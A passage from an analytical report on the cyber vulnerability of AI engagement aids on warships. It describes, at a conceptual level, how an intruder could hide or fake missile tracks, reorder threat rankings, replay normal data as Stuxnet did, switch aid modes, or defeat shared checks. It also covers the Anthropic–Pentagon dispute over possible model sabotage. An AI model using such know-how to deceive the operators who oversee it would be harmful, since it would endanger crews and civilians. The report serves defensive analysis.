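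The Army's chief information officer replied that the memo was part of a process for sorting vulnerabilities by urgency and reducing them. Anduril called it an outdated snapshot of the programme, and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. These answers are reasonable up to a point, because the prototype was at an early stage and security reviews are meant to find such problems before soldiers depend on the software.

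The memo is still useful for judging the argument that takeover is unlikely, because its complaints closely match the second and third premises. If every user can open everything, an attacker with one stolen account can reach the whole system, however well the outer boundary is guarded. The attacker will also go unnoticed if nobody can see what users do.

### Whether anyone would notice

Detection was poor in the tests that GAO reviewed. One test team worked inside a system for several weeks without being detected. Another deliberately made no effort to hide and still went undetected. When a team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators did not suspect one, because unexplained crashes were normal for that system. In another test, the intrusion alarm correctly identified the testers, but the operators had learned to ignore it because it was always red.

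Operators who noticed an attack could not always stop it or recover on their own. In one test they spotted the attempts to break in and tried to block them, but the team easily got round the block. In another they needed outside help to restore the system, and a crew facing an inbound missile would have no time to wait for help.

Training and specialist staff seem to help. Navy ships reported more of the simulated attacks in fiscal 2025 than before, which DOT&E credits to a cyber defence team on board and to responses prepared in advance. It also found shortcomings in how ships report and classify cyber incidents. The exercises are still limited, because commands often allow only controlled, low-impact effects so that the attack does not disrupt the rest of the training.

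A breach of the US Air Force's main cloud platform, Cloud One, is a more recent and more troubling example. Stone and Satter (2026) first reported it for Reuters on 27 November, in *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*. DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026) says that the intruders entered earlier in the year and that the Air Force found them during an upgrade. *Hackers reportedly infiltrated the Air Force's cloud systems* (Holt, 2026) dates the discovery to within the month before the Reuters report, so the intruders may have been inside for weeks or for most of a year. Nicolas Chaillan, who resigned as the service's chief software officer in 2021 and has criticised it since, told DefenseScoop that detection should take minutes.

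The intruders reportedly reached the platform's control plane, a layer separate from the one that runs applications and stores their data. Administrators use it to start and stop servers, change settings and decide who may use what. Someone with full rights there could in principle copy an application's data, replace its software or turn it off without getting past the application's own login. Rees (2026) points out in *Air Force Cloud One Breach* that the control-plane detail comes from one of Reuters' sources and that nobody has said how far the intruders got.

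According to the Associated Press, the intruders compromised no mission-critical or classified system. The Air Force says it does not comment on the security of specific networks. Cloud One holds applications for command and control, logistics and personnel, but no public account describes the takeover of an engagement aid. The breach still counts against the third premise, because the Air Force apparently found the intruders only by chance, while working on the system.

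It also illustrates a risk that DOT&E raises about the cloud in general. Sharing infrastructure among several missions concentrates their cyber risks. A ship or headquarters could protect its aid well and still lose control of it if attackers compromised the platform it runs on.

None of the three premises holds well enough to rule out a takeover. An enemy would need skill, patience and probably some luck to get past all three, and the red teams' recent trouble suggests this may be getting harder. But attackers are improving too. Andrew Lohn of CSET told DefenseScoop that the threat and the number of vulnerabilities were both up, and other experts in the same article expect AI to make breaches faster and more damaging.

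### What control would allow

Suppose an intruder does take over the destroyer's aid. Their options differ with the degree of automation.

| Degree of automation | To cause a wrong engagement | To cause a missed engagement |
|---|---|---|
| The aid only advises | Show a false threat and get the crew to approve a shot | Hide the real threat or label it harmless |
| The aid acts unless someone objects | Create a false threat and prevent an objection in time | Hide or relabel the threat, or cancel the engagement |
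| The aid runs the engagement | Create a false threat or issue the command | Hide or relabel the threat, or withhold the command |

If an aid only advises, the simplest attack is to hide a real missile, because the crew cannot approve an engagement with something that is not on the screen. Causing a wrong engagement is harder, because an officer has to look at the false threat and order the shot. Control of an advisory aid is therefore more useful for getting a missile through than for tricking a ship into shooting down an airliner. Tricking the ship is easier when the displayed probability is already close to the firing threshold, because the intruder has to change it only slightly.

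An intruder can also leave every track in place and correctly labelled, and change only the order of the recommendations. Suppose three missiles are approaching, the crew needs 20 seconds to deal with each, and the last moments to fire at them are 20, 40 and 60 seconds away. The crew can engage all three in that order. If the intruder moves the most urgent missile to the bottom of the list, the crew will be ready to fire at it 40 seconds too late. An officer who compared the deadlines would see the mistake, but the crew has left the ranking of threats to the aid.

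When an aid acts unless someone objects, an intruder benefits if nobody does. In the story of the lieutenant and the laser, an intruder in control of the aid could have faked the missile or changed the firing threshold. They could also have kept the alert off the lieutenant's screen, so that he wouldn't have known there was anything to object to.

Stuxnet is the known precedent for showing operators a normal picture during an attack. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, describes an early version in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013). The malware recorded 21 seconds of ordinary sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it raised the pressure in the centrifuges. Operators in the control room saw nothing wrong, and alarms that relied on those readings did not go off.

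This would be harder to do to a warship. Readings in a centrifuge plant barely change from one minute to the next, but ships and aircraft move all the time, so a crew would soon notice a repeating picture. The intruder would have to let most of the real picture through and alter only the tracks that mattered. Doing that requires a good understanding of the aid, which an intruder might gain by watching it unnoticed for weeks.

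In automatic mode, a convincing false track is enough to make the ship fire. The intruder may only want to use up the ship's interceptors. A ship that carries 32 and fires two at each threat would run out after 16 false tracks, and real missiles could follow. An intruder who can also send commands does not need a false track.

The aid's mode may be a software setting. If it is, an intruder with enough access rights could switch the aid from advisory to automatic. Keeping the aid in advisory mode for safety therefore protects a commander only if the intruder cannot change that setting.

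### Barriers before a shot

Several things could still stop a taken-over aid from causing a wrong engagement:

- The intruder may have the wrong permissions. An account that can edit tracks need not be able to send a launch order, if the designers kept the two apart.
- In advisory mode, an officer must approve the shot. How well people catch bad advice is a matter for experiments on operators.
- The crew may have other information, such as a second radar, another ship's report or a radio call to the aircraft.
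- The launcher may need a key or switch that is wired separately from the aid, so that no software command can replace it.

These barriers provide less combined protection if they share a weakness. Suppose a false target has to pass three checks, and each check misses it one time in ten. If the checks are independent, all three miss it one time in 1,000. But if two of them only repeat what the aid displays, an attacker who controls the aid defeats both, and the chance that all three miss the false target rises to one in ten. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A second radar is an independent check only if its picture reaches the crew without going through the aid. An airliner's transponder, which broadcasts the aircraft's identity, is also useful but can't be fully trusted, since DOT&E ran events in fiscal 2025 on vulnerabilities in transponders.

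Of these barriers, only information from other sources helps against a missed engagement. Launch keys and strict limits on launch orders can stop an unauthorised shot, but they don't stop an intruder from hiding a missile so that nobody fires at it. Hiding a missile is the simplest use of a takeover, and a force that protects its aid only against unauthorised firing remains exposed to it.

### Known cases

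There appears to be no confirmed public case of an intruder taking over a decision aid and causing a wrong engagement. GAO's 2018 audit cites the agency's 1996 warning that attackers had seized control of entire defence systems, many of which supported functions such as weapons. GAO warned then of potentially catastrophic damage but did not report that any shot had been fired.

The best-known report of a similar attack concerns Syria's air defences, which failed to engage the Israeli aircraft that destroyed a suspected nuclear reactor in 2007. Press reports at the time suggested that Israel had interfered with the air-defence network electronically, perhaps by getting inside it. Israel admitted the strike in 2018, but no government has confirmed the reported interference, and the Syrian network was not an AI aid.

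The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that this kind of attack is rare or difficult, because AI aids for engagement are new and both the attacker and the victim would have reasons to keep quiet. A wrong engagement after a takeover would also at first look much like an operator's mistake or a software fault. To tell them apart, investigators would need records of what the aid displayed and what its sensors received, stored where the intruder could not alter them.

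## Shutting the aid down

An attacker usually needs less access to shut an aid down than to control it. Cutting a data link or overloading a server requires no knowledge of how the aid ranks threats, and the attack can succeed even if the ship's crew notices it immediately.

A shutdown does harm only if it keeps advice from the crew when they need it, so a server outage on a quiet night does not affect them. The advice may disappear completely, come and go, or arrive late, which makes it as useless as no advice.

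### Twelve missiles

An invented example shows how these losses differ. Twelve missiles approach a destroyer within 120 seconds. For simplicity, the crew can engage any missile at any point in that time, and every shot hits. With the aid, the crew make an engagement decision every 10 seconds and handle all twelve missiles. Without it, each decision takes 30 seconds, so they handle only four and fail to engage the other eight.

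| State of the aid | Missiles handled | Missiles missed |
|---|---|---|
| Working throughout | 12 | 0 |
| Fails after 60 seconds | 8 | 4 |
| Off throughout | 4 | 8 |
| Takes 40 seconds per decision, and the crew wait for it | 3 | 9 |
| Works for 5 seconds in every 30, and the crew switch each time | 0 | 12 |

The last two cases are worse than having no aid. If each decision with the slow aid takes more than 30 seconds, the crew would be faster without it. The intermittent aid works for 5 seconds, which is too short for an assisted decision, then stops for 25 seconds, which is too short for an unassisted one. If the crew start again at every change, they never finish a decision. Real crews would carry some of their work over, so handling zero missiles is an extreme result, but they would still do better to ignore the aid and handle four by hand.

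The pace of the attack matters as much as whether the aid is working. If the same twelve missiles came over six minutes, a crew without the aid could handle all of them, and the shutdown would do no harm. The shutdown would also matter less if the ship had only four interceptors left, although the aid might choose the four targets better. An enemy therefore gains most by shutting the aid down just as a large salvo arrives. An earlier shutdown would give the crew time to repair the aid or call for help.

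### An aid that nobody trusts

A crew can also lose the benefit of a working aid if they stop trusting it. If they check each recommendation by hand, at 30 seconds apiece, they handle four of the twelve missiles, the same number as with the aid off. An enemy might cause this distrust with a few visible errors or a run of false alarms, and would not need access to the aid afterwards. News of a break-in elsewhere on the network might be enough.

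Ordinary faults can have the same effect. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, warns that as military AI systems become more complex, foreign interference becomes difficult to distinguish from system failure. A crew who see two strange recommendations in an hour may not be able to tell whether an intruder or a bug caused them, and either is a reason to stop relying on the aid.

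A technician can restart a server and show within minutes that it is running, but officers may need to see weeks of correct recommendations before they trust the aid's advice again. In the meantime, one officer may use the aid and the next may ignore it, so the ship's response depends on who is on watch. Distrust is sometimes justified, because if the aid is corrupted, handling four missiles by hand may be better than following its advice on twelve.

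### Whether shutdown is the milder attack

Shutting down an aid is in some ways a less serious attack than taking it over. An aid that has been shut down can't recommend a wrong shot or, in automatic mode, fire at an airliner by itself. An enemy who controls the aid can usually shut it down too, and has other options.

But the argument covers only one of the two kinds of error. In the invented example, the shutdown causes eight missed engagements. A single wrong engagement would outweigh them only if it were more than eight times as bad as a missed one. Shooting down an airliner with 300 people on board could be that much worse if the eight missiles were heading for empty water, but this is unlikely if they were heading for a carrier.

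The argument also assumes that the crew make no more wrong engagements without the aid than with it. This is doubtful, because they have less information without it, which can lead them to fire at a harmless track or let a hostile one through. Suppose there are two tracks on the radar, and the aid puts the probability that the first is hostile at 0.90 and the second at 0.05. With a firing threshold of 0.2, the crew fire only at the first. Without the aid, they can't tell the two apart, so their best estimate for each is the average, 0.475, and they would now fire at both. If the threshold were 0.9, they would fire at neither.

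In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. According to Iran's official investigation, the unit had misaligned its radar after moving, so the airliner appeared to be coming from a different direction. The investigation also found that the operator reported a target, but the message did not reach the command centre, and he fired without the order that the rules required. Canada and Ukraine rejected the report as incomplete, and it describes neither a cyber attack nor an AI aid. If its account is right, the communications failure cut the operator off from the people best placed to identify the object as an airliner.

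In that case the operator broke the rules. Other forces deliberately give an isolated unit more freedom. Under US air-defence doctrine, the commander of a unit that loses contact with its headquarters can take full responsibility for controlling its weapons, within rules set in advance. Kunertova recommends that NATO delegate authority beforehand for situations where time is short, so that commanders are not paralysed. This would reduce missed engagements, but a unit could then fire when nobody outside it can warn that the target is friendly. In 2003 a US Patriot battery without its usual links shot down a British Tornado. Stricter rules for isolated units would reduce wrong engagements but increase missed ones.

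A shutdown gives the enemy less choice about what happens next than a takeover does, but it could lead to just as many deaths.

### Two satellite outages

There is little public evidence on what happens when a force loses an AI aid in combat. The closest comparison is probably losing communications that troops rely on. Ukrainian forces have lost satellite service both to an attack and to a fault.

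On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers got into the management network of KA-SAT, a satellite internet service run by the American company Viasat, and sent commands that overwrote part of the memory in customers' modems. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia. On 24 July 2025, SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink, failed around the world. SpaceX attributed the outage to a failure of the internal software services that run its core network.

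| | Viasat, February 2022 | Starlink, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Cyber attack | Internal software fault, according to the company |
| Duration | Days to stabilise the network; weeks for some customers | About two and a half hours |
| Extent | Tens of thousands of modems across Europe | Users worldwide, including the whole Ukrainian front |
| Repair | Nearly 30,000 replacement modems | Central restoration of the service |

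The attack did more lasting damage and spread well beyond Ukraine, cutting off remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. But its effect on Ukrainian troops is uncertain. Victor Zhora, then a senior Ukrainian cyber official, at first described a huge loss of communications at the start of the war. Later that year he said the military had been affected less than people assumed, because it mainly used other links and kept satellite as a backup.

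By 2025 Ukrainian units depended on Starlink to share drone video and coordinate attacks. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, said during the outage that the service was down along the entire front. Units carried out missions without their usual video feeds and used strike drones for reconnaissance. The founder of a Ukrainian company that collects video from drone crews told Reuters that relying on cloud services to command units was a huge risk.

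An accident lasting less than three hours may therefore have disrupted the troops' work more than an attack whose effects lasted for weeks. The difference seems to depend on how much they relied on the service and what else they could use. The cause still affected the repair and the timing. Engineers can restart a central service much faster than they can replace thousands of damaged modems. The attackers chose the hour before an invasion, while a software fault is no more likely to occur during an assault than at any other time, unless heavy use during the assault helps cause it.

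These two cases show that a force can't judge how serious an outage is by whether an enemy caused it. In the first minutes, the force may not even know the cause. Two cases are too few to establish how often an outage's seriousness doesn't match its cause, and the accounts come largely from Ukrainian officials, who had good reason not to tell Russia how badly an outage had hurt them.

### One system in place of many

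In September 2026, Defense One quoted the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. The Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands in October, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

Replacing many systems with one makes outages happen together, even if it doesn't make them more common. Suppose eight separate systems each do one job, and each is down 1 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons. The chance that two particular jobs, such as targeting and munitions supply, are both down at a given moment is 1 in 10,000. If a single system does all eight jobs and is also down 1 per cent of the time, each job is as reliable as before, but the chance of losing those two together rises to 1 in 100, and the other six fail too. An enemy who wants to stop all eight jobs also has only one system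 to attack.

Merging systems still has advantages. Security staff can watch one system more closely than eight, and every connection between separate programs is another place for an intruder to get in. A merged system also gives people in different headquarters the same picture. The old systems may never have been able to do one another's jobs, so they weren't necessarily all backups. If a force runs several separate copies of the new system, an outage in one need not stop the others.

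If the systems that Maven replaced still work, and people still practise on them, a crew can use them in an outage. Once the force has switched them off and the experienced users have moved on, Maven may be the only system anyone knows how to operate. Kunertova advises NATO to preserve its ability to send information over "rehearsed secondary systems" instead of just making a digital copy of every existing procedure.

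### When a supplier withdraws

A force can also lose an aid without an enemy attack or an accident, if the company that supplies it decides to stop or restrict its use. Starlink is again a reported example. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage over parts of southern Ukraine during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in September 2022, and that troops had lost communications as a result. The company disputed the report.

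In a dispute between the US government and Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, a central issue was whether an AI company could do the same to a model in military use. Claude is a general-purpose model, not an engagement aid, but defence contractors build it into products for the government. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses. When Anthropic refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk in March 2026.

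The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the evidence. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" the model or alter its behaviour in the middle of an operation. He pointed out that one of Anthropic's executives had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, and said the company's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to go beyond the limits. A crew under missile attack would have no time for such a call, so an aid that had to wait for one would be useless to them.

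Anthropic answered that its limits were purely contractual and that it had no technical means of enforcing them. It gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. A deployed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot see what military users ask it. To change the model, the company has to train a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The court found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop the questioned operation, and the company's chief executive had told the Pentagon that he had no objection to it.

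The government then changed its argument. In his declaration of 17 March, Michael said that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were saying that the Pentagon's true concern was the risk of Anthropic deliberately poisoning a new version, not real-time access.

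On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and had given no articulable reason to suspect it of sabotage. She noted that many defence technology suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update, so the risk was not specific to Anthropic. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

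A second case, under a different law, had the opposite result. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude, by two votes to one. Anthropic had said it had no remote "kill switch", but the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version. The Pentagon cannot use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber", the majority wrote, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also held that the law requires no bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, explains that the judges took "deny" to mean simply declining to grant or allow something. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deceptive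 and subversive acts, which would not include a contractor openly enforcing its terms.

The appeals ruling is the latest in the dispute. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still open in mid-November, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a page in Clearinghouse's database of court cases. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

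The two courts disagreed about the law much more than about the technology. On the evidence in the August order, Anthropic could not have switched off a deployed model during a battle. The appeals court's point concerns a slower loss. If a force stops receiving new versions, its aid still works as well as it did on the last day of the contract, but the aid becomes less useful as enemy weapons and tactics change. If the force accepts a new version, that version may refuse requests that the old one accepted. Something similar happened in 2025, when a US public health agency found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record indicates malice.

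A supplier that runs the aid on its own computers, or provides the link to it, can cut the service at once. A navy choosing an aid therefore needs to know where the software will run, who can stop it, and what the contract allows.

In the Anthropic dispute, the government itself made the fastest withdrawals. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the government's personnel office blocked its staff from using Claude the same day. The Pentagon gave its units up to 180 days to remove it, which left them some time to find a replacement and learn to use it.

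## Whether the human operator would catch it

When a compromised aid can only advise, the safeguard is that an officer can refuse its bad advice. To do so, the officer must notice that something is wrong, have information that did not pass through the aid, have time to use that information, and be free and willing to overrule the aid.

All four have to hold in the same engagement. If each had a 90% chance of holding when the ones before it did, the officer would stop the bad advice about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), and the ship would act on it about one time in three. Nobody seems to have published measurements of these probabilities for a warship's crew, but researchers have tested parts of the chain on airline pilots, army cadets and members of the public.

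### Noticing

Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2019), in *Safety vs. Security*, put 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 in a flight simulator. Each flew the same half-hour route four times, once for practice and three times under attack. In one attack, the collision-avoidance system repeatedly gave warnings of aircraft that did not exist, with instructions to climb or descend. In another, the ground-proximity system sounded a "pull up" alarm about 500 feet above the ground on a normal approach. In the third, the landing system guided the aircraft to a point two kilometres too far along the runway.

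Most pilots worked out that something was wrong, but often late. At the first false ground alarm, 20 of the 30 abandoned the landing, which they generally described as an automatic reaction. When the collision warnings were false, 26 pilots turned the system down or off, after an average of about four or five false instructions. The false landing guidance was subtler. It led 26 pilots to give up their first approach, at an average height of 930 feet, just over a minute from touchdown. The other four landed because they could see the runway well enough.

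It was reasonable for the pilots to obey at first. Pilots must follow a collision-avoidance instruction within seconds, because ignoring a real one could be fatal, while obeying a false one usually wastes fuel and time. But a ship's crew that needed four or five false threats to become suspicious might already have fired at some of them.

The pilots also had advantages that a ship's crew would lack. They knew the study was about cyber attacks, though not what the attacks would be or when they would come, and they were not under fire. But they flew without a full second pilot. Smith and colleagues also cite an earlier simulator study in which airline crews noticed most of the attacks on their navigation systems but missed some. Operators in real weapon tests have done worse. Those in the GAO audit, for example, mistook a deliberate reboot for one of their system's usual crashes.

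A bigger limitation is that each of the three attacks gave the pilots something to question, such as an alarm or a runway in the wrong place. An aid that does not warn of a real missile gives the crew nothing to question. Psychologists call acting on bad advice an error of commission, and failing to act because the system raised no alarm an error of omission. The experiments in this section measure only errors of commission. The evidence is therefore weakest for attacks that hide a missile, which are the easiest attacks on an aid that only advises.

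### Information from outside the aid

The pilots given false landing guidance could check it against lights beside the runway, which show whether an aircraft is too high or too low. The false radio signal did not affect the lights. Haibei Zhu, Mary Cummings and colleagues have studied a similar check for people who supervise several drones at once. If someone falsifies a drone's reported position, the operator can compare the drone's camera image with the map.

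That check requires landmarks and a video link that hasn't been tampered with, so it would be little use over open water. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Taylor (2025) falsified student pilots' navigation data but not the view outside the cockpit, so they also had an independent source of information. Taylor notes that research on false satellite signals often concentrates on the technology and neglects the pilots.

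A crew cannot check a track 30 miles away by eye. It may have no other source of data, such as a second radar, or may receive that data only through the aid.

Even with a good outside source, an operator may learn that something is wrong but not what it is. After the false landing guidance, eight pilots worked out that only the vertical part of the landing system was at fault and kept using the rest. Eleven others could not identify the problem and stopped using the whole system, which they could do because they had other ways to land. A weapons crew that stopped using an entire aid because of one false track would lose its help with all the real ones.

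### Time to check

In the earlier example of a ship with 60 seconds to launch, the crew has 45 seconds left after the aid's recommendation. If checking a track against an independent source takes 30 seconds, the crew can check one and still have 15 seconds to act. With two tracks, the checks take 60 seconds, so the crew must either leave one unchecked or fire too late.

An enemy can therefore defeat the check by adding a second track, real or false, without making the original false track any more convincing. A larger crew could check several tracks at once, but only if it had enough people, radios and screens that did not depend on the aid.

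An attack can also create extra work that leaves the operator less attention for checking. Smith and colleagues report that 29 of the 30 pilots felt their workload rise during the collision attack, partly because they had to keep responding to the warnings. A study they cite found that pilots under attack lost some of their capacity to monitor their instruments.

### Willingness to overrule

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid more than its accuracy justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an aid that should be followed.

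In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested both on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from a picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. The experimenters then gave them advice that was right or wrong at random, said it came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answer.

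People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the trials with advice. When the advice came from the AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The pattern is plausible, but switching is not in itself a mistake, because someone who switched after correct advice used the aid well.

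In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) separated good advice from bad. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis covers the easier rounds, in which the picture contained enough detail to show when the advice was wrong.

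When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3 per cent of trials and the public in 18.2 per cent. The rates across all these trials were about half as high, at 3.9 per cent and 9.0 per cent, because they include trials in which the AI was right. The results are encouraging for the armed forces, because the cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public.

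Both groups also appeared to reject correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that people discount good advice more readily than they accept bad advice. This finding is doubtful because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. It counts 516 cadet trials, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 per cent is about 519). If so, a cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

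The lower rate of following bad advice is better evidence, but it may not hold in combat. The cadets could see a picture of the aircraft, their mistakes had no consequences, and they had not relied on this aid for long. They were also better at the task than the public, with 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent, which is barely better than guessing. The difference between the groups remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores. But the public had answered three years earlier, so the comparison cannot establish that West Point's training was the cause.

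Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they believed that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of the time, against 4.6 per cent when testing was still under way). That is sensible as long as the aid is still the one that passed the tests, but an intruder who takes over a well-tested aid benefits from the same trust. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review of earlier research, which found that people make more errors by following automation when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A takeover may therefore be most dangerous when the crew has the most reason to trust the aid.

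Operators may also have less freedom to disagree with an aid than participants had in the experiments. Horowitz and Kahn point to two accidents in 2003 in which US Patriot missiles killed three people, partly because automated tracking and identification failed. Established practice had favoured the automatic settings. Kahn and colleagues warn that an organisation's procedures could require people to trust an aid more than it deserves, so that an operator could rely on it too much by following orders, even without any personal bias.

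### The USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport, and flew towards the ship. About seven minutes later the ship's missiles hit the airliner. The ship's combat system, Aegis, combined radar and other data for a crew that had to decide quickly whether to fire, though it was not an AI aid.

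Aegis tracked Iran Air Flight 655 accurately, and the crew decided what the aircraft was. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988) found that Aegis had worked as designed. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added in his review that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify an aircraft's type. The official record doesn't support the account people sometimes give, in which a computer mistook an airliner for a fighter. Nor does it support the account by Kahn and colleagues, in which Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the answer.

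The recorded data differ sharply from what the ship reported later that day.

| | Recorded data at launch | The ship's report |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder | Civil code only | A military code that Iranian F-14s used |
| Aircraft type | Not determined | F-14 fighter |

The error seems to have started with a single transponder reading. An operator selected the airliner's track as it left the airport, but the device that read transponder codes did not follow the track automatically. It stayed pointed at the airport, where a military aircraft on the ground may have answered. The operator announced an F-14, and someone attached that label to the track on the large display. The military code appeared briefly, and the ship's main system never recorded it.

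Once the crew believed the aircraft was an F-14, some of them reported things that fitted that belief. One petty officer repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. A Navy medical team suggested that stress had led him to unconsciously distort the data to match what he expected. The captain's air-defence adviser passed the reports on without looking at the readout directly in front of him. Another crew member remembered the airliner at 7,800 feet, which was its height as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

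Some information suggested that the aircraft was civilian. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge it. Crew members on a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, thought the track was a civilian flight and recalled telling an officer on their own ship, who did not remember hearing it. The *Vincennes* also had the airline timetable, but the flight had left 27 minutes late. The aircraft did not answer repeated radio warnings, probably because its pilots were not listening to the emergency frequency.

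The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the possible threat and deciding to fire. For much of that time he was dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun, while a hard turn threw books and equipment around the control room. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, said the captain really had less than a minute to decide.

The reviewers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Fogarty thought that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his combat system. Crist thought that the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that any one error had decided the outcome, because without the F-14 label the track would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", heading for the ship and not answering. His view is the most worrying for human oversight, since it implies that even a crew with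 accurate data might have fired.

The case also suggests that an intruder may not need to fake the complete picture, because a single false label planted early might lead a frightened crew to misread correct data. One shootdown cannot establish how often this would happen, but it is a reason to doubt that a crew would notice the inconsistencies in a false picture.

Officials also repeated the crew's mistakes in public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first announced that the aircraft had been diving and outside its normal air corridor. The investigation, which used the ship's data tapes, found that it had been climbing inside the corridor.

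### Too much trust and too little

An attacker who controls the aid benefits when the crew trusts it too much, because they act on whatever the attacker makes it recommend. If the attacker wants the aid out of use instead, a crew that distrusts it may stop using it on their own.

In the simulator, 12 of the 30 pilots switched off the ground-proximity system because of false alarms, and 11 switched off collision avoidance for the same reason. Pilots therefore gave up a working protection in 23 of 60 flights, or 38 per cent. None of the 12 would have trusted the ground-proximity system again later in the flight. They switched it off because the repeated alarm was distracting and they were sure of their position, but they also lost its warning of real high ground.

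Cruz and colleagues treat distrust itself as a hazard, and build their ballistic missile scenario around a crew that trusts its aid too little. Johnson and colleagues call for "appropriate trust" between operators and AI systems. But how much trust is appropriate depends on whether someone has attacked the aid, which the crew usually doesn't know.

An invented example illustrates the conflict. Suppose an aid gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong in normal use and 500 are wrong after a takeover. A trusting crew rejects 40 per cent of the wrong recommendations and 2 per cent of the right ones. A crew trained to be suspicious rejects 90 per cent of the wrong ones but also 30 per cent of the right ones. A crew with a good independent check rejects 90 per cent of the wrong ones and only 2 per cent of the right ones.

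| Crew | Mistakes in normal use | Mistakes after a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 6 wrong accepted, 20 right rejected | 300 wrong accepted, 10 right rejected |
| Suspicious | 1 wrong accepted, 297 right rejected | 50 wrong accepted, 150 right rejected |
| With an independent check | 1 wrong accepted, 20 right rejected | 50 wrong accepted, 10 right rejected |

After a takeover, the suspicious crew makes 200 mistakes and the trusting crew makes 310, but in normal use the suspicious crew makes more than ten times as many as the trusting one. If takeovers are rare, training crews to be suspicious could do more harm than the attacks it guards against. This calculation counts all mistakes equally, and a force that feared shooting down airliners far more than missing threats might still prefer the suspicious crew. The crew with an independent check makes no more mistakes than either of the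 others, with or without a takeover. Making people more or less suspicious reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, while giving them better evidence can reduce both.

### The case for keeping a person in charge

Despite these doubts, an operator who catches two in three bad recommendations is far better than automatic mode, where nobody is there to stop a compromised aid. Human oversight is worth keeping even if it is imperfect, but a force that overrates it may spend too little on its other protections.

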